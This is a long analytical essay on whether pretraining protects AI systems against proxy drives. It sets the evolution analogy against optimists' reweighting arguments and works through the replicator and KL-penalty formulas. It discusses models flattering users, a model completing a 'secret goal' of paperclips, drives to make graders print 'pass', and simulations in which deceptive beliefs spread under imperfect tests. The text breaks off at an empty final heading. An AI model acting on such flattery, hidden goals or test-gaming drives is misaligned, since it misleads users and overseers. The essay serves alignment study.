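# Whether a pretrained starting point protects AI against proxy goals, given that evolution also worked on inherited drives

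## The argument from pretraining and the reply from evolution

Developers build AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT in two broad stages. They first train a neural network to predict human text, then train it to behave as they want, largely by scoring its attempts at tasks. AI safety researchers have long worried that a system trained on scores may pursue something that merely tended to accompany a good score. Some think the first stage makes this much less likely, because the second stage can draw on humanlike behaviour the network has already learned and need not create motives from nothing. Others reply that natural selection also acted on existing brains, and humans still came to want sugar and sex for their own sake, whether or not these lead to descendants.

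### Selection and training

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ from one another, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and those differences affect how many offspring survive. The variants that leave more descendants then become more common over the generations. A variant spreads because of what it did for its bearers in the environments where they lived, regardless of what it would do in other environments.

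Biologists often measure evolutionary success by inclusive fitness, which is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, including its effects on relatives weighted by relatedness. A woman is half as closely related to her niece as to her daughter, so helping her sister raise two extra children counts about as much as raising one extra child herself. Writers on AI tend to shorten this to "having as many children as possible", which is close enough for their comparison.

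Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Given the opening of a news article or a forum thread, the network assigns probabilities to what comes next, and training adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to make the real continuation more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he is after the same job. A good continuation depends on what each of them wants and believes, as well as on grammar. A pretrained network, or base model, can therefore write like many sorts of people, kind and unkind. It has a wide range of dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, whatever mechanism produces them.

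Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, as part of what developers call post-training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training strengthens the tendencies behind the high-scoring attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) breaks the procedure into a base model, a reward function (the rule that assigns the scores) and a set of prompts. The dispute over the comparison with evolution is mostly about the base model and how far it determines the result of training.

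### The evolution analogy

The best-known form of the analogy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Broadly, they argue that natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the humans it produced want other things, such as tasty food, friendship and beauty. In their view, selecting an AI for one thing can likewise produce an AI that wants something else.

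Yudkowsky and Soares explain the mechanism in their book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, using squirrels as the first example. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring would need some grasp of winter, food and mating, but its ancestors had to get through winters long before they had brains capable of that. Mutation could, however, produce a slight urge to hide nuts. Animals with the urge survived more often, and over time it became a compulsion. They explain sweetness the same way. It would have been very hard for mutation to produce genes that gave an animal a concept of nutrition and tied its preferences to that concept. A direct link from the taste of sugar to pleasure was much easier to produce, and it mostly led animals to nourishing food among what was then available, although the tastiest foods on sale today are bad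 for the people who eat them.

An urge like the squirrel's is a drive, meaning a disposition to pursue something for its own sake and not as a calculated step towards something else. On this account, the taste for sweetness is also a proxy drive. It is directed at something that went with the target where selection took place, and it persists where the two separate. This separation is usually called decoupling. In evolution the target is reproductive success, though some critics deny that selection has a target. In the AI case the target is what the developers intend, for example real helpfulness.

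In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other …*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point to sperm and egg banks, which gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring. Most people ignored it. The page also describes an online poll that asked whether respondents would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. About 49% of the more than fifteen hundred respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly advise against taking the poll very seriously (the offer came from "a shady superbeing", and the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers).

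They describe two routes to the same kind of result in AI. First, training may instill shallow impulses because those are the easiest way to better scores. They think this happened with flattery, because training often rewarded language models for flattering users and the models now seem to have something like a basic urge to do it, even with users who are sliding into psychosis. Second, the training data may fit two aims equally well, such as "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". Models do flatter users, but the behaviour alone does not show that they pursue flattery for its own sake, as the comparison with the squirrel requires.

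Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives a more abstract reason to expect the pattern. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a drive that agrees with the target in every training case, however far the two diverge elsewhere. Abilities should therefore carry over to new circumstances better than good aims do. Humans, for example, learned to reach the Moon, but they also invented contraception, which lets them satisfy their sexual drives without reproducing.

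In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased its core claim as that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind helps little in predicting what that mind will want outside the original setting. This is a stronger claim than that proxy drives arise, since someone could accept that AI systems will have proxy drives and still think it possible to predict which ones.

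### The reply from pretraining

Optimists argue that evolution had to build drives, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model mostly adjusts dispositions the model has already learned from human text. This adjustment, usually called reweighting, makes some dispositions stronger or more common and others weaker or rarer. If training does nothing more than this, it is unlikely to produce a new compulsion like the squirrel's, and the history of evolution is a poor guide to the outcome.

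Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes roughly this view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and that researchers believe post-training selects among these more than it gives the model "a de novo goal" (one made from scratch). He presents this as a prevailing belief while arguing against people who think that training inevitably makes AI seek power.

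Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, give the reasoning behind it. In their persona selection model, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect this partly because post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and partly because reusing an existing character is an easy way to fit the training data. They contrast this with programs that learned chess and Go from random starting weights, with no human games to imitate, so any goal-directedness those programs have cannot have come from human characters.

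In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), an optimist called Simplicia replies that the danger depends on where the search for abilities happens. If pretraining does most of the searching, by copying the steps people take to solve problems, a little reinforcement learning for steering is much less dangerous than reinforcement learning that has to discover the abilities itself. She adds that developers often include a penalty for drifting from the base model, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty becomes enormous for outputs that the base model would almost never produce.

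Experiments, mostly in mathematics and coding, support the general picture. Some use a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a success if any of a model's *k* attempts at a problem is right. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that models beat their own base models after reinforcement learning when *k* is small, but that the base models often catch up when *k* is large, because they could already produce the right answers, only rarely. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) cites growing evidence that current methods may "simply amplify or sharpen" what the base model can do. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did somewhat more, matching different types of problem to different strategies, all of them present in the pretraining data.

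These results are about skills. A model that already had every proof strategy it later used might still come to care about something new, and pass@*k* would not detect it. The optimist still has to show that what holds for abilities also holds for motives. Marks and colleagues do discuss motives, but they acknowledge that it is poorly understood whether post-training only draws out what is already there. They also expect that claim to weaken as developers scale up post-training, although they had not noticed their model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training was scaled up heavily.

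Even if the reply is entirely right, an AI's goals will be familiar but may still be unsafe. Marks and colleagues describe starting Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, which the model then completed with making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training rewarded that goal, which is a stock example from stories about AI takeover. So the text a model learns from can supply bad dispositions as well as good ones, and the dispute with the pessimists is over whether training also adds drives that didn't come from the text.

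### The counter-reply

Pessimists can grant nearly all of this and still object to the contrast it draws, because evolution did not start from nothing either. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Natural selection worked on inherited neural machinery. Our ancestors already had appetites, reflexes and reward circuits.
2. It mostly adjusted that machinery, strengthening, weakening or reconnecting parts that were already there.
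3. The results include proxy drives, such as the taste for sweetness and the sex drive.
4. So starting from existing dispositions does not by itself prevent proxy drives.
5. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model is like natural selection in the relevant respects.

If all five hold, a pretrained starting point does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will leave a model free of proxy drives. The argument has no standard statement, and its parts come from separate sources, some of them written by optimists.

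The background to premise 1 is in the abstract of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), which states that every brain is the product of generations of selection and has innate structure, whereas artificial networks often start from random weights. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to stating premises 1 to 3 together when they write that it was easier for genes to make taste buds and "link them to an existing reward system" than to wire up a concept of nutrition. Marks and colleagues also support premise 2, noting that evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to many uses across the vertebrates and inferring that deep learning will also tend to reuse what it already has. A pessimist can accept this inference and reply that the taste for sugar is also a case of reuse.

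Premise 4 is an intermediate conclusion that needs slightly more support than the three premises before it provide. It also requires that adjustment produced the proxy drives. If the ancestors already had the same drives in the same form, selection merely kept them, and the example is not evidence of what adjustment can produce. Whether adjustment did produce the drives is a factual question, and the answer may differ between sweetness and sex.

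*The Standard Analogy* contains something close to premise 4, in an exchange about breeding. Its pessimist, Doomimir, cites experiments in which selecting insects for small populations produced cannibalism of larvae rather than the restrained breeding one might have hoped for. Similarly, selecting the hens that laid most in a shared coop produced bullies that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia agrees, and explains the cannibalism as the simplest change that "draws on existing variation". These are good examples of selection on existing stock going wrong, but weaker examples of proxy drives, since a hen may bully without pursuing bullying for its own sake.

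On premise 5, Yudkowsky and Soares do assert a likeness. They describe gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, as repeatedly amplifying whatever traits seem to perform well. But they say this about AI training in general, and when they discuss human data directly, they make a different argument that doesn't rely on inherited brains. In *If AIs are trained on human data …* they ask whether such training gives an AI a better chance of caring about the things people care about, and answer "Yes, but this doesn't help much". They say that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but that knowing the word "kindness" is different from being guided by kindness, and that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

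### How much rests on the fifth premise

Premises 1 to 4 refute the claim that a process which starts from existing dispositions, and mostly adjusts them, never produces proxy drives. The human sweet tooth is a counterexample, and one good counterexample is enough. But a pretrained start could still make proxy drives rare. Similarly, the death of a driver wearing a seat belt refutes the claim that seat belts prevent all deaths, but it doesn't show that belts are useless or that the next crash will be fatal.

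The pessimist needs premise 5 to get from evolution to a forecast about AI, and the following critics could all reject it while accepting premises 1 to 4. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay by a critic who shares some of the pessimists' conclusions, rejects it because selection shapes a genome, which then has to specify an animal's adult wants through the accidents of development, while a training run shapes the AI itself. Quintin Pope makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that little of what each generation learns passes to the next. Simplicia objects that evolution supervises only through allele frequencies, which are a very thin signal, while developers can supply as much feedback as they like on the details of behaviour.

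Other writers would replace the evolution analogy. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes the breeding of dogs from wolves as the closer match, because breeders choose their animals' environments, much as developers choose the training text and design the rewards. Breeding also works on inherited drives, with a person directing the selection. This analogy does not obviously favour the optimists, as the hens show, but it changes the question from whether selection on existing stock produces proxies to how often it produces them under a careful breeder.

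Premise 5 could also be true without making proxy drives likely. "Alike in the relevant respects" might mean only that the same kind of failure is possible in both cases, and then the argument shows only that it can happen in AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that a process that selects things by some criterion can produce things whose goals differ from that criterion. To estimate how likely this is in AI, one would need to know how strongly the rewards favour a proxy over the intended behaviour, and how much the model tends towards each to begin with.

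If premise 5 failed, that would remove one argument for expecting trouble, but it would not show that reinforcement learning is safe. Although Amodei rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, he takes seriously a more moderate worry that doesn't depend on evolution. The worry is that models already develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive.

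## What it means to reweight an existing disposition

Optimists and pessimists both describe selection or training as adjusting existing dispositions, but "adjusting" covers several kinds of change. Some can add more to a mind than others, and the standard equations describe only some of them well.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose some squirrels in a wood hide nuts and others don't. Selection may make the hoarders more common without changing how hoarders behave. Training reweights a language model's dispositions in the same way when it changes how often the model does things it already does. For example, a model that corrects users' mistakes in 99 answers out of 100 and flatters them in the other one might come to flatter them in 50.

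Selection can also change a drive's strength or its threshold, which is the weakest trigger that sets it off. The squirrels might each hide more nuts, or start in August instead of October. A model might flatter more heavily, or start flattering people who only hint that they want it.

Relinking connects an existing drive to a new trigger, or an existing trigger to a different drive. A squirrel that hides pebbles as eagerly as nuts has an existing drive with a new trigger. A model that picked up an encouraging tone from text addressed to small children might use the same tone with adults who present bad business plans.

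Finally, selection or training can add a new component, such as an urge to store food in a lineage where no animal had stored anything. In a model, it might be a drive to make a grading program print "pass", if the model had learned nothing like that drive from its pretraining text.

In the strict sense, reweighting means changing the share, strength or threshold of existing dispositions. In a looser sense, it also includes relinking, which forms a new connection between existing parts. Adding a new component isn't reweighting in either sense.

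The two sides don't always mean the same thing by "reweighting". Optimists who expect reinforcement learning to make existing dispositions stronger or more common are using the word in the strict sense. The pessimists' premise that evolution mostly strengthened, weakened or reconnected inherited machinery requires only the loose sense. If the human proxy drives came from reconnecting that machinery, then reweighting in the loose sense can produce proxies. An optimist could accept that and still hold that training a language model is reweighting in the strict sense.

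There is no sharp line between reweighting an existing disposition and creating a new one. An urge too faint ever to affect a squirrel's behavior would look new if selection made it a thousand times stronger. A drive relinked to new circumstances is also new in one sense. But a change in the relative weights of existing dispositions can be defined exactly.

### How selection shifts shares

The usual equation for it is the replicator equation. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives this version for a population that reproduces in separate generations:

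x′ = x · f / f̄

Here x is a variant's share of the population, f is its fitness (roughly, how many offspring its bearers leave on average), f̄ is the population's average fitness, and x′ is the variant's share in the next generation. A variant with exactly average fitness keeps its share, whether that average is high or low. In continuous time, the share grows at the rate x(f − f̄).

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The average fitness f̄ is the same for every variant, so it cancels when one variant's equation is divided by another's. Each generation therefore multiplies the odds between two variants by the ratio of their fitnesses.

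A variant that starts at 1% of the population, with a 5% advantage over the alternative, has starting odds of 1 to 99, which grow by a factor of 1.05 per generation. For the variant to reach half the population, its odds must grow 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. To reach 99%, its odds must grow 99-fold again, for a total of about 188 generations. After 50 generations, the variant still makes up only about 10% of the population.

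The variant's log-odds rise by the same amount each generation, about 0.049, which is why *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats log-odds as the natural coordinates for the equation. Rarity therefore delays a variant with a steady advantage but doesn't stop it. A variant that starts ten times rarer, at 0.1%, needs only about 47 more generations to reach half the population. Doubling the advantage to 10% would make up for that delay, since it cuts the original wait from 94 generations to 48.

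### How a penalised reward shifts probabilities

The matching result for language models concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training without the penalty. The optimal model would then put all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and if there were a single best output, it would produce only that one. They point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

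With the penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The number β sets the price of departing from it. The best possible model now gives each output the probability

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent version. Expanding the penalised objective and collecting the logarithms gives a constant minus β times the divergence between the model and the distribution in the formula (the target). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the model matches the target.

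The formula describes single outputs, but it also holds for a disposition if all the outputs that express it get the same reward. Suppose a proxy disposition, such as flattery, accounts for 1% of a model's answers to some prompt, and its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's.

| Starting share | Reward lead | β | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | any | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | about 7% |
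| 1% | 1 | 0.1 | about 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | about 69% |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

At a β of 0.5, the proxy's odds of 1 to 99 grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. At a β of 0.1, they grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises the proxy's share from 1% to more than 99%. If developers remove the proxy's reward lead, its share stays at 1% whatever the value of β.

The change in odds depends only on the lead divided by β, so whether a β of 0.1 is weak or strong depends on the scale of the rewards. A lead of 1 changes the odds as much as 41 generations of a 5% advantage when β is 0.5, and as much as about 205 generations when β is 0.1.

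### Why the formulas match

Both formulas multiply each starting share by a factor for success, then rescale the results to add up to one. Bayes' rule for revising beliefs has the same form. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true), divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

| | Natural selection | Penalised reinforcement learning | Bayesian updating |
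|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | variant's share | probability in the starting model | prior probability |
| Multiplier | fitness | exp(reward/β) | likelihood |
| Divisor | average fitness | Z | probability of the evidence |
| Result | share in the next generation | probability at the optimum | posterior probability |

Harper and Shalizi independently noticed the match between selection and Bayes' rule, Shalizi in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Korbak and colleagues make the link for language models, treating the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the reward is evidence only about which outputs score well, and, as they acknowledge, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) is always a proxy for what people want. An update that has exactly the form of Bayes' rule can therefore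 still move a model away from what its developers intended.

A pessimist who cites the match as evidence that reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in the relevant respects would be reading too much into it. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, observes that the replicator equation describes proportional growth in general, and that many systems have this form without doing any inference. For example, when savings accounts have different interest rates, each account's share of the total follows the equation, but the accounts don't develop drives. The match does mean that any conclusion that depends only on the multiplication holds for both evolution and training. One such conclusion is that success counts relative to the competition.

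Selection and Bayesian updating also differ in what can affect the multiplier. Harper points out that a variant's fitness can depend on how common all the variants are, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) gives the example of sex ratios. In the simplest model, when a population has too many males, selection favours parents who produce daughters. That advantage disappears as daughters become common, whereas a fixed reward stays the same however common the rewarded behaviour becomes.

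Current training often departs from the penalised formula. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, leaves out the penalty, as did several earlier papers. Without the penalty, the length of training can have much the same effect as β. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that is a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, where training can change only the weight on each. It shows that the weights follow the replicator equation exactly under natural gradient ascent, a method that measures its steps by how far the probabilities move. After time t, each weight is proportional to its starting value times exp(reward × t), which is the penalised formula with 1/β replaced by t. This fits an observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that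 an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its start.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator equation but describes it as an idealisation of standard training. In the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues, ordinary gradient ascent includes an extra factor that makes rare behaviours change more slowly. If there are two behaviours and one has a reward lead of 1, their equations imply that, at the same step size, its log-odds rise about fifty times more slowly than under the replicator equation when its share is 1%, and twice as slowly when its share is 50%. A low starting share may therefore be better protection in practice than the replicator equation implies, at least if training stops early, although the highest-scoring behaviours still take over given enough time.

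### When two traits score alike

Many traits vary by degree and don't come in distinct variants that one could count. Body weight is one, and the strength of an urge is another. For these, the geneticist Alan Robertson found a result that Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, call his Secondary Theorem of Natural Selection:

R = cov_A(z, w)

R is the change that selection causes in the average of trait z from one generation to the next, and w is relative fitness, an individual's fitness divided by the population's average. The right-hand side is the additive genetic covariance of z and w, which measures how much the genes that raise the trait also raise fitness when the genes' effects are added up.

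The word "genetic" matters because a heritable trait can be associated with survival without evolving. Hajduk and colleagues studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. About 40% died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and the heavier ones were more likely to survive. Weight and survival were both partly heritable, but the researchers found no sign that genes for weight were also genes for survival. Good and bad periods seem to have affected both, in which case the apparent selection for weight would have no effect on the next generation. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* describes a similar case in blue tits, which came to lay earlier in spring over more than 40 years. Laying date is heritable, but its genetic component showed no trend.

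Under the theorem, a trait's response depends on its covariance with relative fitness, not on what the trait is for. Suppose that two urges vary independently and that each has a covariance of 0.1 standard deviations with relative fitness. Both will strengthen by 0.1 standard deviations in a generation, even if one of them would be useless or harmful in a different environment.

If the two traits always occur together, selection is even less able to spread one without the other. Sober discusses a population in which some organisms have hearts, which both pump blood and make a thumping noise, so the two traits spread equally. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini had argued that in such a case there could not be selection for one trait and not the other. Sober replies that there is selection for pumping, because pumping causes the extra survival, and that an experimenter could show this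 by muffling the sound or stopping the pump. This seems right, but it does little to ease the worry about proxies, because the causal difference can't affect which trait spreads until some organisms have one trait without the other.

The penalised formula gives the same result for a language model. If two dispositions earn equal rewards on every training prompt, their multipliers cancel and the odds between them don't change. Suppose that a model's good answers come nine times as often from a wish to help as from a wish for approval, and that the scorer can't tell the two apart. After training, the ratio is still nine to one. The outcome then depends on the prior, which is encouraging only if pretraining favours the intended disposition. By contrast, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours pulls further ahead of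 the rarer one, as long as some other behaviour scores worse.

Exact ties are probably uncommon, and small leads add up. At a β of 0.1, a lead of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.6.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a case of strict reweighting in a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model played each about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Alice became the dominant character. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled questions, although the underlying questions were identical. Training on B-labelled questions instead made Bob dominant.

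The set-up was deliberately artificial. The researchers present it as proof that such failures are possible, and as a special case of a broader account, the behavioral selection model. The reward could not penalise Alice's refusals because they never came up in training. So even strict reweighting, which adds no new disposition, can make a model worse outside training.

### A simulation of imperfect tests

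A test usually tracks what its designers care about only partly. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated selection under such a test. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has both a test score and a true value. Models with better scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation, while true value has no direct effect. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test score is positive and its true value is negative.

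In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between test score and true value. With no correlation, a quarter of beliefs should be deceptive before selection, and about 35% were deceptive afterward. With a perfect correlation, none were. As the correlation increased from zero to perfect, the average true value at the end rose from about −0.03 to 0.40, but the average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43. The scores alone would therefore have been almost no help in telling a good outcome from a bad one.

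Stronger selection made the populations settle sooner but had little effect on where they settled. This is roughly what one would expect when the set of available beliefs is fixed, because selection can only favor beliefs that already exist.

Another version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. The test favoured the benign and deceptive clusters over the neutral one, but it couldn't separate those two on average because their average scores were the same. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end. Some of this increase may come from the counting method, since a belief from the neutral cluster also counts as deceptive if it has a positive score and a negative value. When the deceptive cluster supplied half of the beliefs at the start, the final figure was about 55%.

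Eicher then let mutation swap in random beliefs from the wider pool. Under the strongest selection, the average score rose from about 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not improve. Eicher also tried two ways of improving the tests. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Gradually making the score track value more closely reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores somewhat. Combining both changes with mutation reduced that share by about 9 points and raised true value, with no significant loss in scores.

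The simulation assigns each belief a fixed value and treats beliefs as acting independently, so its percentages aren't estimates for real systems. It is also closer to companies choosing which models to copy and build on than to a training run on one network. In the simulation, how well the test tracked true value mattered much more than how strong selection was, and that order of importance does carry over.

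### Where the equations mislead

If real training always worked like the last row of the earlier table, where zero stays at zero, that would be very good news for optimists. This is roughly true for skills, because a reward can't strengthen an attempt that never happens. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that several popular algorithms all increase the probability of a correct answer, or some rising function of it. They add that these algorithms can't make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can ever produce a correct answer.

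In living populations, though, a type at zero frequency need not stay there. Mutation creates new variants, and recombination puts old ones together in the same animal for the first time, which could be one route to relinking. Iacovacci splits the change in average fitness into two parts. One comes from selection among existing types and is proportional to the variance in fitness, so it vanishes if all types are equally fit. The other comes from the average effect of new mutations. The replicator equation contains only the first, and the parallel with Bayes' rule no longer holds once the second is included. Iacovacci credits Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) with showing that selection plus mutation can't be written as a Bayesian update.

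Whether training has anything like mutation depends on what counts as already being in the model. A language model assigns some probability to almost every string of text, so few outputs start at exactly zero, though many are so improbable that they effectively do. Training changes the network's weights, and a small change can produce behaviour that the model hardly ever showed before.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, randomly changed the weights of pretrained models and tested the results on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In large models, many of these changes improved performance on some task, usually while making others worse. When they tried 5,000 random changes and had the best 50 of the resulting models vote on answers, they mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models with up to 8 billion weights, although part of the gain came from better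 formatting of answers. An optimist can say that pretraining had already put these specialized models within reach. A pessimist can answer that being within reach is a much looser standard than already being present, and that proxy drives the base model never expressed might meet it too. Like the pass@*k* results, the experiment tested skills, so it doesn't settle the question about drives.

The replicator equation also leaves out chance, since it assumes a population so large that luck averages out. The appendix to *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the standard approximation for a single new copy of a variant with advantage s in a large population. Its chance of eventually taking over is about 1 − exp(−2s), or roughly 10% for an advantage of 5%. Most of the risk of disappearing comes early. According to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*,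 a new copy with a small advantage normally has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

The outcome in the worked example depends on how many animals the 1% represents. In a population of 100 it is one animal, and the full formula gives the variant about a 10% chance of taking over. In a population of 1,000 it is ten animals, and the chance is about 63%. In a population of 10,000 the variant is almost certain to take over, and the estimate of 94 generations is a good approximation. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* makes the general point that a deterministic model works well once a variant is common enough.

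Training, like evolution, is subject to sampling luck. If a disposition appears in 1% of answers, about 37% of batches of 100 answers won't contain it. But the model can still produce it in later batches, whereas a gene variant that has died out returns only if mutation makes it again.

The penalised formula's most serious gap, for a language model, is that it handles every prompt separately. It gives the best probabilities for the answers to each training prompt and would leave the answers to all other prompts unchanged. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change the answers to others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives how one training step changes the answers to another prompt. The change is a sum over the training examples, and each term combines the reward for that example with a measure of how much its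 answer and the answer to the other prompt depend on the same weights.

Pleiotropy, where one gene affects two traits, is similar. Sober notes that selection for a useful trait can also spread a neutral or harmful one. In the same way, training could strengthen a disposition that no reward favoured, because it depends on the same weights as one that scored well. Alice's refusals spread this way, because training the model to answer as Alice on A-labelled questions also made it answer as Alice on B-labelled ones. Developers also rely on this carry-over, because they can train on only a limited set of tasks and need good behaviour to extend to the rest.

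## What makes a drive a proxy

Training can strengthen a disposition that no reward favoured, as it did with Alice's refusals, but an unwanted disposition isn't automatically a proxy drive. A drive is a proxy if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent pursues the drive's object for its own sake.
2. Selection or training favoured the drive because pursuing that object served the target in the environment where the selecting took place.
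3. The drive persists in conditions that the agent could realistically reach and in which it no longer serves the target.

The word "reach" matters because every drive fails in some imaginable world. Hunger would be deadly on a planet where all the food was poisonous, but the term "proxy" would be useless if that were enough to make hunger one. Reachable conditions are those the agent may well meet or could bring about. On this definition, the taste for sweetness was a proxy drive before anyone refined sugar, because humans could learn to refine it. A model could likewise have a proxy drive throughout training, even while its behaviour looked good.

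### What a proxy is not

Someone who works only for the pay will stop working when the pay stops. For that person, work is an instrumental goal, a step towards something else, rather than a drive.

A drive that evolved only as a by-product isn't a proxy, because selection didn't favour it for its own effects. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, divide what evolution produces into adaptations, by-products and random effects. A by-product contributes nothing itself but comes attached to something that does, like the sound of a heartbeat. If a fondness for shiny pebbles came along with good colour vision and never helped anyone survive, people might seek pebbles for their own sake, but the fondness wouldn't be a proxy for anything. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "by-product" more loosely when it calls human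 goals "historical byproducts". Parental love, for example, is presumably an adaptation in Tooby and Cosmides's sense, since it spread by keeping children alive.

Mistaken perception is also different from a proxy drive. A man who puts salt in his coffee, thinking it is sugar, wants sweet coffee and has no drive towards salty coffee.

### The informed-agent test

One way to tell these apart is to let the agent learn that what it pursues no longer leads to the target, and see whether it keeps pursuing it. The worker and the man with the salt stop. People with a proxy drive continue, but so do people with a by-product drive, so the test must be combined with evidence about why the drive spread.

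Suppose a woman chooses a drink with a calorie-free sweetener. Sweet foods gave her ancestors energy, but she knows this drink supplies none. If she chooses it over the same drink unsweetened, and expects no other benefit from it, she wants sweetness for its own sake. Choosing it over the sugared version would show only that she doesn't want the sugar.

The test works for aversions too. Tooby and Cosmides discuss a mechanism that seems to dampen sexual interest between people who spend their first years together. Among human ancestors, such people were usually siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up in small, close groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. They presumably knew they weren't siblings, but knowing this didn't make them attracted to one another.

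Habits complicate matters, because a person can keep doing something out of habit without wanting anything from it. In a related test, psychologists make a reward less valuable and see whether the behaviour that earned it continues, as a habit would. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that made them ill, and later returned them to the lever with no reward on offer. Animals that had trained only briefly now pressed less, which suggests they had been pressing to get the reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the researchers instead let mice drink their fill of the flavour they had been earning. Mice with little training then pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour.

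Another version is closer to the informed-agent test because it breaks the link between pressing and food without making the food less rewarding. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, experimenters start giving the animal its food whether or not it presses. The animal then presses less.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that if researchers don't reduce the reward's value enough in these experiments, they will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Similarly, if the woman half suspects that the sweetener in her drink contains calories after all, she isn't an informed agent, and her choice is weaker evidence of what she wants.

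They also test a different link from the one in the evolution argument. A mouse that stops pressing when it is full was pressing for the food, but this doesn't show whether it wanted the food for its own sake or as a step towards having young. To test that, someone would have to inform the mouse about reproduction.

### Squirrels and nuts

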